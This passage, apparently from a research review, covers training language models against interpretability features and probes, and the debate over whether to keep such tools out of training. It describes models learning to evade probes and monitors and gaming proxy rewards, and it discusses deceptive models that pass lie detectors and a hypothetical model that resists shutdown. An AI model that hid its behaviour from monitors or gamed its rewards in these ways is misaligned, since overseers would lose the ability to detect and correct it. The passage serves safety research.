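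Most scores for other abilities changed by less than two points, but performance improved consistently on maths problems in several languages (MGSM) and fell slightly on instruction following (IFEval).

| Model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary RL | RL with steered rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MGSM | 46.80 | 46.48 | 52.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, MGSM | 70.12 | 70.96 | 72.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MGSM | 76.56 | 77.64 | 82.40 |
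| Qwen3-1.7B, IFEval | 42.29 | 40.10 | 40.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | 71.04 | 70.42 | 68.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, IFEval | 71.98 | 72.29 | 71.25 |

A model stuck in a loop never reaches an answer, so less looping could explain some of the gain in maths. The team chose this method over a feature penalty to protect harmless repetition. Some IFEval requests call for such repetition, asking the model to repeat the prompt before answering it. The drops in IFEval scores are small enough to be chance, but the team doesn't report scores for those requests separately.

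The experiment also doesn't show whether the SAE is necessary. A developer could make a looping response by repeating a passage from a normal response. Comparing the two kinds of negative example would show whether it helps that the model generates the loop itself.

### Steering for variety

Steering rollouts can help reasoning if it is used to make them more varied rather than better. In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) take the differences in raw activations between right and wrong solutions to the same problem, sort them into three clusters and average each cluster. This gives three steering directions, which they update during training. For each problem, they generate two normal rollouts and two steered along each direction, and a checker grades all eight.

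Steered text also comes from a slightly different model than the one being trained. Zeng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the unsteered model to its probability under the steered model, up to a cap. If steering raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the token counts a quarter as much. This reduces the influence of wording that the model would hardly ever use without steering, which was one of the problems the Qwen team had met. The algorithm published in *Qwen-Scope* does not include this correction.

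On six maths benchmarks, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 25.47% with GRPO to 30.34%. On Qwen3-8B, the gain was smaller, from 48.96% to 50.83%.

| Steering during training | Maths average |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 25.47 |
| Three directions, right and wrong labels shuffled | 27.56 |
| Three random directions | 27.76 |
| Three directions, reversed | 27.87 |
| Three directions from right and wrong solutions | 30.34 |

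Steering in random directions produces almost half of the gain, and steering away from right answers works as well as steering at random. Steering the finished GRPO model without further training raised its average by only 0.34 points. Steering therefore helps mainly by leading the model to try different solutions, from which the checker picks the good ones. It does little to improve answers directly.

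That also explains why reversing the sign does much more damage in SAEPO, where the features help determine which tokens to reinforce and a reversed score reinforces the wrong ones. In Zeng and colleagues' method, the checker still determines the reward, so a badly chosen direction mostly wastes a rollout. They didn't try SAE features as directions, so it isn't known whether these would work better than raw differences.

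### Training a policy to choose features

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, use reinforcement learning to train a small network that steers a language model, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Before each new token, the small network reads the residual stream at one layer and picks one SAE feature, and the method adds that feature's direction with a fixed strength. The small network is the policy, and its actions are features instead of words. They train it with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that also trains a second network to predict the reward.

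Cho and colleagues limit the policy's choice to a small starting set of features plus those that have already been active in the response, which keeps it from settling on a few features. They train a separate policy for each task. The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with about 16,000 features.

The gains are uneven, and some have little to do with choosing the right feature:

- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.4%. Most of this came from giving answers in a valid format. In a matched comparison, simply forcing the unsteered model to answer A, B, C or D gave 55.19%, and the learned policy gave 55.55%.
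- On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the score rose from 41.5% to 49.1%. Always amplifying the most active feature gave 48.0% with no learning at all. The same classifier also supplied the training reward and the test score, which leaves room for proxy gaming.
- On BBQ questions where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, a test of social bias, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 65.9%. Random features and the most active feature both scored slightly below the unsteered model, so here the learned choice seems to matter.

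A policy can also reduce accuracy on tasks it wasn't trained for. The one trained on MMLU lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points, so a developer would have to know the type of question before turning the policy on.

Cho and colleagues value the method mainly as a diagnostic tool. It records the feature chosen at every token, so they can look for places where one choice leads to a right answer and another to a wrong one. Unlike SAEPO, the method has to keep running after training, which adds 8% to 9% overhead to text generation. But the SAE continues to match the model it was trained on, because that model's weights don't change.

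## How training on a feature can spoil it

A feature can guide training only while it tracks the behaviour it stands for, and training can break that link in four ways:

- The score improves but the behaviour doesn't. This is proxy gaming, and it can happen while the feature goes on measuring exactly what it always measured.
- The model keeps the behaviour but represents it along directions that the feature doesn't read. This is signal decay caused by training on the feature.
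- The model changes for other reasons, until its activations no longer resemble those the SAE learned to reconstruct. This is also signal decay, but nobody aimed the training at the feature.
- Feature labels shape the training data, the data shape the next model, and that model's SAE supplies the next labels. Each round can narrow the range of concepts in the data.

The remedy depends on why the feature fails. Refitting an SAE can correct for drift, but it can't fix a feature that was a poor proxy from the start.

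### A higher score without better behaviour

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of robot control, shows proxy gaming without any training. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. The researchers took SAE features from Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The features reflected the stage of the task and, in a small pilot, were associated with success. The researchers then repeatedly generated several candidate action sequences and had the robot carry out the one with the highest SAE reward.

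The chosen sequences had much higher SAE rewards than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. Choosing sequences at random, or by random features, had the same success rate. Octo-Base on its own succeeded in all four, and the researchers' sampling procedure succeeded in three. Four episodes are too few to show that the SAE reward did harm. Still, the much higher reward didn't visibly improve performance, and signal decay can't be the reason because the model's weights never changed.

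A developer could easily make the same mistake with a language model. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO. The model earned a reward only if it gave the right number in a required answer format. After a short run, the share of responses that met both conditions rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Many of the features that grew along with the reward respond to formatting, and one whose correlation with the reward was 0.93 is active on paragraph breaks. If a developer chose features by their correlation with this reward and trained on them, the model might just learn to write more paragraph breaks.

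### A toy case with two numbers

Suppose a behaviour has a strength of h₁ + h₂, but the feature reads only h₁. The training examples call for a strength of 2, and the developer adds a penalty on the feature:

loss = (h₁ + h₂ − 2)² + λh₁²

Both terms are zero at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, where the feature is inactive and the behaviour is as strong as it needs to be to fit the examples. This is the minimum for any positive λ, so a heavier penalty only makes training reach it sooner. The table shows gradient descent from h₁ = h₂ = 1, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1.

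| Step | h₁, which the feature reads | h₂ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.99 |

The penalty's effect is mostly temporary. The penalty lowers h₁ immediately, while h₂ starts to grow only after the behaviour has dropped below its target. A developer who stopped at step 3 would report a 15% reduction, but by step 50 that reduction has almost disappeared. The misbehaviour that returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs may have followed a similar course, and Goodfire predicts much the same for gradient projection.

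Now let the examples call for a strength of 0:

loss = (h₁ + h₂)² + λh₁²

The minimum is now at h₁ = h₂ = 0, so the conflict disappears. Moving the behaviour into h₂ would raise the loss, because the examples discourage the behaviour wherever the model represents it. Stray Chinese characters in Thai answers are close to this case, because the example answers contain none. Training on pirate texts while penalising a pirate feature is closer to the original case.

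If the examples don't affect the behaviour, only the penalty does. Training then moves h₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves h₂ at 1, because the penalty has no gradient along h₂. Half of the behaviour remains, but the feature no longer detects it.

A feature that read all of the behaviour would close this escape route. With a penalty of λ(h₁ + h₂)² and a target of 2, the behaviour settles at 2/(1 + λ), which is 1 when λ = 1. The behaviour itself is weaker, and the model fits the examples less well. Whether this happens in real training depends on how much of the behaviour the feature reads and how easily the model can learn to produce the behaviour another way.

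### Passing a gradient through a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with probes, whose scores have the same form as an SAE's pre-activations. The researchers trained two models that initially complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual refusals. At each step, the model wrote responses, a probe scored every token for harmfulness, and the gradient ran through the probe into the model. A second loss term kept the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

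With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the responses stayed above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale. This happened with every type of probe tested, including one with a sparse ReLU layer much like an SAE's encoder. The model had moved its activations across the probe's boundary and kept complying with harmful requests. The second loss term covered only harmless requests, so nothing in the training required harmful answers. As in the toy case with only a penalty, the feature can stop activating even when no training example requires the behaviour.

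The researchers then refitted the probe after every model update, using the model's current activations on a fixed set of labelled responses. The model's responses now became substantially less harmful. The same approach made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

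Refitting didn't stop the model from satisfying the loss in unintended ways. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Training against a harmfulness probe gives the model something to avoid without an example of a good answer to follow.

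Newly trained probes could still detect both properties after training. For harmfulness, they ranked a harmful example above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% for the original models. These probes were tested on stored responses from a dataset, so the result shows that the trained models still represent harmful and harmless text differently, but not that a probe would detect a model's own attempts to hide something.

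### Using the score to choose examples

A developer can also use a probe to pick training examples and then discard the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared this with a penalty in the loss, using the same kind of probe on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. To pick examples, they had the model write five responses to each prompt. They then trained it with DPO to prefer the response with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. In another run, they used an ordinary text classifier to choose the pairs for comparison.

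To test the penalty, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity score to the loss. As in the toy case with a target of 2, the examples train the model to do what the penalty discourages. In the table, AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a toxic response above a clean one.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, original probe | AUC, newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
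| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | not reported | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by a probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| SFT on toxic comments | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| SFT with a penalty on the probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |

With the penalty, the original probe became slightly worse, while new probes worked as well as before. This is consistent with a small shift of toxicity into directions the original probe doesn't measure. DPO with the probe reduced toxicity, which started at 23%, much more than the penalty did, and the original probe still worked.

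The oddest result is that probes did worst after the training run that never used one. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to tell the pairs apart by probe score rewards it for keeping the representation that the probe reads. The figures may also be unstable, since each condition had a single training run and few toxic responses remained to test the probes on. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the classifier's lead over the probe and the penalty's effect each amount to three responses.

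Training can also make an alarm less accurate without changing the AUC. If training lowers every response's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off less often. Wehner and Fritz think that something like this happened in their runs, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy.

Researchers have also trained models specifically to evade detectors that read activations, and have succeeded against some types of detector but not others.

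### RLFR: taking the reward from a fixed copy

In reinforcement learning, developers can read the reward from a copy of the model that never changes. Goodfire tested this in February 2026 with a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards, or RLFR. Despite the name, it uses probes and not SAE features. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied it to hallucinations, or false factual claims, in Gemma 3 12B. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search, and trained probes to predict its verdicts. The method has four stages:

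1. One probe finds the factual claims in a response, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the new text.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads that text. One probe on the copy's activations scores retractions, and another scores corrections. The copy also grades the text for legibility and relevance, and the reward is the product of these grades and the probe's score.
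4. Reinforcement learning updates the model, for about 360 steps in total.

Because the copy is frozen, the same text always gets the same probe score, however training changes the model's activations. The model can raise its score only by writing different text. It could still find text that fools the probe, as it could with any reward model.

On held-out prompts, the complete system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This system includes the probes that flag claims as the model writes, and it generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the reward probes to help choose one. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

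| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Later text improves once corrections appear in the response | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

So the change in the model's unaided writing accounts for about a sixth of the 58% reduction. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and corrections placed in its responses, so roughly half of the 58% can be achieved without reinforcement learning.

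The improvement doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims. Without the corrections in place, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per response, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini chose its responses in 50.9% of blind comparisons. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

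The probes still worked after training. At test time, the monitoring probes were run on the trained model's own activations. With corrections placed in the response, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they flagged 56% of all false claims. The reward probes are a harder test of this, because training optimised for their scores. Corrections were equally good whether these probes were run on the trained model or the frozen copy, although Prasad and colleagues checked this in only one run.

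Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the paper, attributes this partly to running the probes on a frozen copy of the model, since no gradient can then flow from the probes into the model being trained. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't pass a gradient through the reward either. The frozen copy's particular advantage is that changes in the trained model's activations can't alter the score. Measuring how much this matters would require a matching run with the probes on the model being trained.

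Gemini also supplied the probes' labels and graded the final responses. If it consistently accepted some kind of false claim, the probes could learn to reward such claims and the evaluation would miss the error. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

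### How far ordinary training moves the activations

An SAE can also stop fitting its language model when the model is trained without using the SAE's features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies this by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and analyzing it with SAEs fitted to the original model. Since the SAEs' weights are fixed, any change in a feature's activation on the same text must come from the language model. But if a feature activates more weakly, the model could be representing the concept either less strongly or in a different way.

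Du and colleagues used a fixed SAE to track Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of GRPO, from step 0 to step 600. They compared the features active at each checkpoint with those active in the original model, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. This overlap fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. They call this a turnover of about 28%, but if the two sets are the same size, about 17% of the original features had dropped out. The share of variance the SAE did not explain rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%.

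Most of the change was near the output. The largest change in any feature's mean activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24, and 0.060 at layer 27, the layer studied most closely. This complicates the use of SASFT, whose penalty works best in the last layers.

These figures may understate how quickly an ordinary SAE becomes outdated. Du and colleagues trained theirs on activations from all the checkpoints, including later versions of the model, whereas a developer usually has an SAE trained only on the base model. They also measured activations at the last token of the prompt, and changes during the model's answer could be larger.

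Zhao and colleagues provide a better test, since they fitted SAEPO's SAE to the base model alone. The SAE still suited the trained policy fairly well (see the previous section), and their other final models kept at least as many of their most active features as that policy did. Together, the two studies suggest that a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning leave most of an SAE's features usable, though a developer who trains on four features still has to check those four.

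### Narrowing from one model to the next

Features can also shape the training data for a series of models. Suppose an SAE has features for the concepts in 80% of the training data but not for those in the other 20%. For each new model, developers keep half of the previous data and replace the rest with text written to activate existing features. The share of data about concepts without features then falls from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5% over three rounds. As these concepts become rarer, the next SAE is less likely to learn features for them.

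Feature coverage could be 100% in every round, because it counts only features in the dictionary. If developers take the retained half from the original data each time, the share stays at 10% after the first round. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists keeping real data alongside synthetic data as one of the proposed remedies for models that deteriorate when trained on model-written text.

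Wrong labels could also become self-confirming. One SteerRM feature tracks Markdown headings and code blocks, but its label is about software installation. A generator working from that label would probably write installation instructions full of code blocks, which would activate the feature and pass the filter. The next model might then link installation and formatting more closely, which would make the wrong label fit better.

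Gupte and colleagues tested the part of this loop in which each model trains on text written by its predecessor, but they didn't use features to choose the text. They ran five generations of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. To separate the effect of synthetic text from that of further training, they also trained a matching series of each model on new human-written text at every generation. By the fifth generation, the models trained on synthetic text had higher perplexity on real text, meaning they predicted it less well. Their perplexity was 2.13 times that of the matching model for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

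Relative to the human-text series, an SAE fitted to the original model reconstructed each generation of Pythia less well than the one before. In Gemma, an early layer hardly changed, a middle layer changed moderately, and a late layer changed a lot. Fine-tuning the SAE on each new model restored most of the reconstruction quality.

For Pythia, however, it didn't restore the usefulness of single features. Probes limited to the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the human-text series, while probes on the whole dictionary did about as well. The information was still there but spread over more features.

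Refitting an SAE can change what its features represent even if the SAE still reconstructs activations well. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 on one feature and 0 on another, and refitting turns both directions by 45 degrees. The concept now has a strength of about 0.71 on each. The two features together reconstruct the activation as well as before, but neither one alone captures the whole concept. A developer who refits an SAE therefore has to choose and test the features again, because a feature with the same number may not represent the same concept.

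Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after refitting, so the effect may depend on the model. Gupte and colleagues trained each series only once. They used no human text in the synthetic series, which makes the deterioration faster than with mixed data.

### What each way of using a feature leaves open

| Use of the feature | Proxy gaming | Concept moves elsewhere | Drift | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
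| Gradient through the trained model's activations | Possible | Direct pressure to do so | Possible | Only if the model's text trains later models |
| Reward read from a fixed copy | Possible | Can't raise the reward | The copy stays fixed, but the text it reads changes | Only if the model's text trains later models |
| Choosing or writing data | Possible | No direct pressure | Only if developers reuse the SAE on a changed model | Possible, especially over several rounds |

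Proxy gaming can happen with all of these uses. With a gradient or a reward, the model may find activations or text that score well without the intended behaviour. With data, a developer may raise coverage without improving the trained model.

A fixed copy protects the reward, but a monitor that reads the trained model could still become less accurate, which is why Prasad and colleagues' test on the trained model's activations matters. The probes' readings from the copy may also become less reliable as the policy writes text unlike their training data.

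SAEPO falls between training through a feature's gradient and scoring text with a fixed copy of the model, because it applies its SAE to the activations of the policy being trained. As those activations drift, the same response can get a different score, which changes the training signal.

Backpropagating through a feature in the model being trained is easiest to justify when the training examples already discourage the behaviour, as with language switching. If the examples teach the behaviour or have no bearing on it, reading the feature from a fixed copy of the model, or using it only to choose training examples, puts less pressure on the feature. Some researchers would keep interpretability tools out of training altogether.

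### Warning signs during training

Developers can't detect most of these problems from the feature's own score, so they need a second measure of the behaviour that doesn't depend on the feature, such as a script detector for language switching or human grading of new responses.

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The score improves, the second measure doesn't, and the feature still responds to the same text as before | Proxy gaming |
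| The feature weakens, but a newly trained probe still finds the behaviour | The concept has moved elsewhere |
| Reconstruction gets worse on ordinary text, and features unrelated to the training change too | Drift |
| Coverage stays high, but new human-written text is harder for the model to predict or the SAE to reconstruct | Narrowing |

These checks should start early and continue to the end. In Du and colleagues' main run, about 86% of the growth in features occurred in the first 50 of 600 steps. But in the toy case, the behaviour recovers only after an early improvement, so a single check at the start would give the wrong answer.

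Developers should test on the training prompts as well as new ones. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the average response to a training prompt shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the answer. Its responses to held-out problems kept their normal length, so testing only on those would have missed the change.

Features that are not used in the reward can reveal side effects of training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent earned a small reward for each message it sent and began sending duplicates. SAE features showed that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A text search confirmed both patterns.

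A developer can also predict which features should change and investigate the ones that change unexpectedly. Bhalla and colleagues did this for DPO by comparing how active groups of features were in preferred and rejected responses. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how those groups changed after training. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%, so a developer could still miss a rare side effect.

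## Deciding which tools to keep out of training

The warning signs in the previous section depend on a second measure of the behaviour, one that wasn't used in training. Some researchers want interpretability tools to be that measure, and would keep them out of training so that developers can trust them afterwards. Others think this would give up a promising way to control what a model learns. The two sides argued publicly in early 2026, after Goodfire said it wanted to use interpretability to guide training.

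### Why a test should stay out of training

Machine learning researchers hold back some of their data as a test set, because a model that trains on the test questions can score well on them without being able to answer any others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses using interpretability as a test set for alignment in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers would train a model without using its internals, then examine them to check whether the model lies or hides its aims.

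Suppose 95% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones pass a lie detector test. An honest model is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as a deceptive one. If developers train against the detector, some models may become honest, while others learn to represent their lies in a form it misses. If 90% of the models that are still deceptive now pass, they are almost as likely to pass as honest ones, so passing is very weak evidence of honesty.

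People who hold this view reason that a developer who trains only on a model's answers can still check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training has also shaped the chain of thought, the developer can check the model's internal activations. But if training has shaped the activations too, the developer has nothing left to check.

"The most forbidden technique", a phrase that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz popularised in 2025, means training a model on what an interpretability tool reveals about its thinking. The fear is that a model penalised for visible bad thoughts will go on having them where the tool can't detect them. "Forbidden" refers to a norm among safety researchers.

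### The dispute over Goodfire

In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, argued for using interpretability in training in the company's essay on intentional design. He describes current training as "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective, and start again, hoping that the evaluations cover everything they care about. Engineers would call this open-loop control, like running a heater on a timer. McGrath wants closed-loop control, like a thermostat, with tools that show developers what the model is about to learn from each example while they can still change it.

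McGrath gives two main reasons. A person's written feedback contains far more information than a single reward, and feature labels could help direct it to the relevant parts of the model. Models also learn unintended lessons from data, as emergent misalignment shows, and these are especially hard to foresee in reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model acts. McGrath accepts that naive training against a probe ruins the probe, but says that simple changes have worked so far, citing the hallucination work described in the previous section.

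themanxloiner, in *themanxloiner's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the funding was a big deal. One commenter replied that there was now a lab whose "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment with interpretability and train against the measurement, and guessed that this would make interpretability harder overall. The same thread contains a sharp objection to McGrath's main argument. It calls the guess-and-check loop "one of the biggest assurances we have" that nobody is optimising a model's internals to look good.

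In the thread, McGrath said he would endorse these methods for a frontier training run, one that produces a company's most capable model, only with a strong way to keep training and testing separate. The critic called this a substantial update, and agreed that separate tools might help and that researchers should measure how large the effects are. They still disagreed about who should do the measuring. The critic thought Goodfire's commercial focus and past use of non-disparagement agreements made it a poor choice. McGrath replied that such agreements were no longer in Goodfire's standard paperwork.

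McGrath and the critic also disagreed about who would end up using the methods. Goodfire's *Our Series B* (2026) offers partnerships to teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems", but McGrath thought the leading AI companies were highly unlikely customers because they would want exclusive rights, they could build the technology themselves, and Goodfire could hardly help them change their training software without revealing its methods. McGrath still declined to rule them out, partly because a safe method would be worthless if nobody used it on the systems that mattered most. The critic answered that an acquisition of Goodfire would avoid most of these obstacles.

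That prediction seems more plausible than it did in February. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. But the talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. This suggests an interest in diagnosis and isn't evidence that OpenAI planned to train on the results.

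### The narrower case for doing the research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more limited argument. Nanda doesn't know whether using a model's internals in frontier training would do more good than harm, and thinks researchers should find out. Internals might help with goals that are hard to specify by behaviour alone, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, or behaving well for reasons other than being watched. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason why this should be acceptable for behaviour but never for internals. Whether it is acceptable for internals depends on facts that nobody has established.

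Nanda also questions how much would be lost if training broke these tools. In early 2026 he didn't trust any existing lie detector and regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. Training also might not break every interpretability tool. It might break a linear probe but leave a nonlinear one working, or break the probe for one concept and no others.

Critics reply that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. If a method seems to stop cheating and nobody has shown that it hides the cheating instead, companies will probably use it. Nanda expects this not to happen for now, because frontier training software is difficult to change. That seems a weak safeguard, since a developer can run a probe on finished responses and add its score to the reward. One participant in the debate estimated that this would take a few days to build. An ordinary reward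 model is already much like a probe on a language model's last layer.

They disagree about particular methods too:

- Some think a probe used only for reward is safer than one that passes a gradient into the model. Others guess that it is worse, because a model that learns to avoid the probe by trial and error may learn a general way of hiding that defeats other probes as well.
- Nanda worries most about refitting a probe again and again during training, since this puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. The refitting experiment in the previous section is mildly reassuring, because new probes still worked afterwards, though only on stored text.
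- The subject probably matters as well. Nanda is fairly relaxed about using internals to improve a model's coding style or its grasp of a user's culture, and more concerned about methods that could damage the detection of deception.

### How much of the behaviour the signal captures

A middle view is that the danger of training against a signal depends on the signal and the behaviour. Training can remove the behaviour, or it can change how the model represents the behaviour so that the signal misses it. The outcome depends on how useful the behaviour is to the model and how much the changed representation would disrupt the rest of the model's computation.

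A model might learn to avoid being shut down because staying on helps with almost any goal. Training against a linear probe on a few SAE features would probably fail, because the behaviour is very useful to the model and the probe covers only a few of the ways it could represent the plan. A signal that captured the structure of the reasoning would be much harder to evade, because the model couldn't disguise the plan without also damaging its ability to plan. Developers could also apply such a signal early, to a bad habit that the model doesn't need.

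The two-number toy case in the previous section has the same structure. Nanda adds that an intervention can work without being unbreakable, as long as getting around it is harder than learning the wanted alternative. That would fit the results of concept ablation on insecure code.

This seems the most useful of the positions, but few current features meet its standard. Most published evidence shows that a feature is active on the right text and that steering it has an effect, but not that it captures *all* of a behaviour. A developer without that further evidence should assume the model has other ways to represent the behaviour.

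### Cheap tools for training, costly tools for testing

McGrath proposes, as a compromise, training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run throughout training, and he suggests SAEs and similar methods that break a model into parts. A test before release happens once, so it can use slower tools. For this test he suggests activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents given plenty of time to investigate a model.

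The compromise works only if the tools fail in different cases. Suppose 100 models each have a hidden fault, and an SAE and an oracle each detect 80 of the faults. If developers train against the SAE, they fix at most the 80 faults it detects, and the oracle then has to find the other 20. It finds 16 of them if the two tools' failures are unrelated, but only 8 if 12 of the oracle's 20 misses are faults the SAE also missed. The oracle would have detected 80% of the faults in a trial before training in both cases, so developers need to measure a test tool on models already trained against the other tool.

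McGrath himself points out that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how different the tools can be. If a model computes something in a form that these tools are too simple to express, they could all miss it. He is more hopeful about oracles and other language models that interpret activations, because they can express more. He also calls every proposed solution hypothetical and says each would need extensive testing before anyone used it near a frontier training run.

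### Natural language autoencoders as a test tool

Anthropic has since developed a different kind of tool and used it in audits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the SAE's list of features with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

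1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor, cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

The verbalizer and reconstructor first train on another Claude model's summaries of text, after which they explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, and the reconstructor trains directly to reduce the difference between the two. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance. Nothing in the objective requires the descriptions to be readable or true, but the initial training and a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer can change keep them readable.

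During the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA helped explain why an early version of the model had answered an English prompt in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. A SASFT-style penalty on a Russian feature might have stopped the Russian answers and left the faulty examples undiscovered.

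They also used NLAs to look for cases where a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. In a separate trial, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with an NLA did better than those without one, and could succeed without seeing the data that caused the problem.

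An NLA's descriptions can contain false details. For text about a historical dynasty, the description might include a king the text doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use other methods to check what an NLA's descriptions suggest.

An NLA is only partly independent of an SAE. It can describe a concept that an SAE lacks or has split among many features, because it isn't limited to a fixed dictionary. But both tools read the residual stream, learn by reconstructing it, and leave part of it unexplained. Training could move a behaviour into the part that neither reconstructs, where both would miss it. A good test would be to train a model against SAE features until they stop activating while the behaviour continues, then check whether an NLA still detects it.

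An NLA also remains a test tool only as long as developers keep it out of training. They could easily train on it by having a language model score the NLA's descriptions and using the scores as a reward.

### What the laboratories say they do

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from fully explaining how models work towards research that could help safety within about 18 months. The priorities include catching misaligned behaviour during training and deployment, investigating its causes, and predicting how training will affect alignment. The team changed focus partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes the chain of thought less useful as a check.

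A detector can run throughout training and alert a person to misbehaviour without affecting the model's updates. We therefore can't infer from Lindsey's priorities whether Anthropic uses internals as a training signal.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced a change similar to Anthropic's, from reverse-engineering models towards solving practical safety problems. These statements concern research and testing, so they don't show what either company trains on.

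A company can also break its own rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes technical errors that exposed chains of thought to the oversight signal used in training. One error affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A company could also accidentally train against a probe if it keeps the probe's scores in a database that the reward software can read.

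### Choices for a developer

Keeping a tool out of the loss function isn't enough to reserve it for testing, because its results can influence the model in other ways.

| What the developer does with the result | How the test affects the model |
|---|---|
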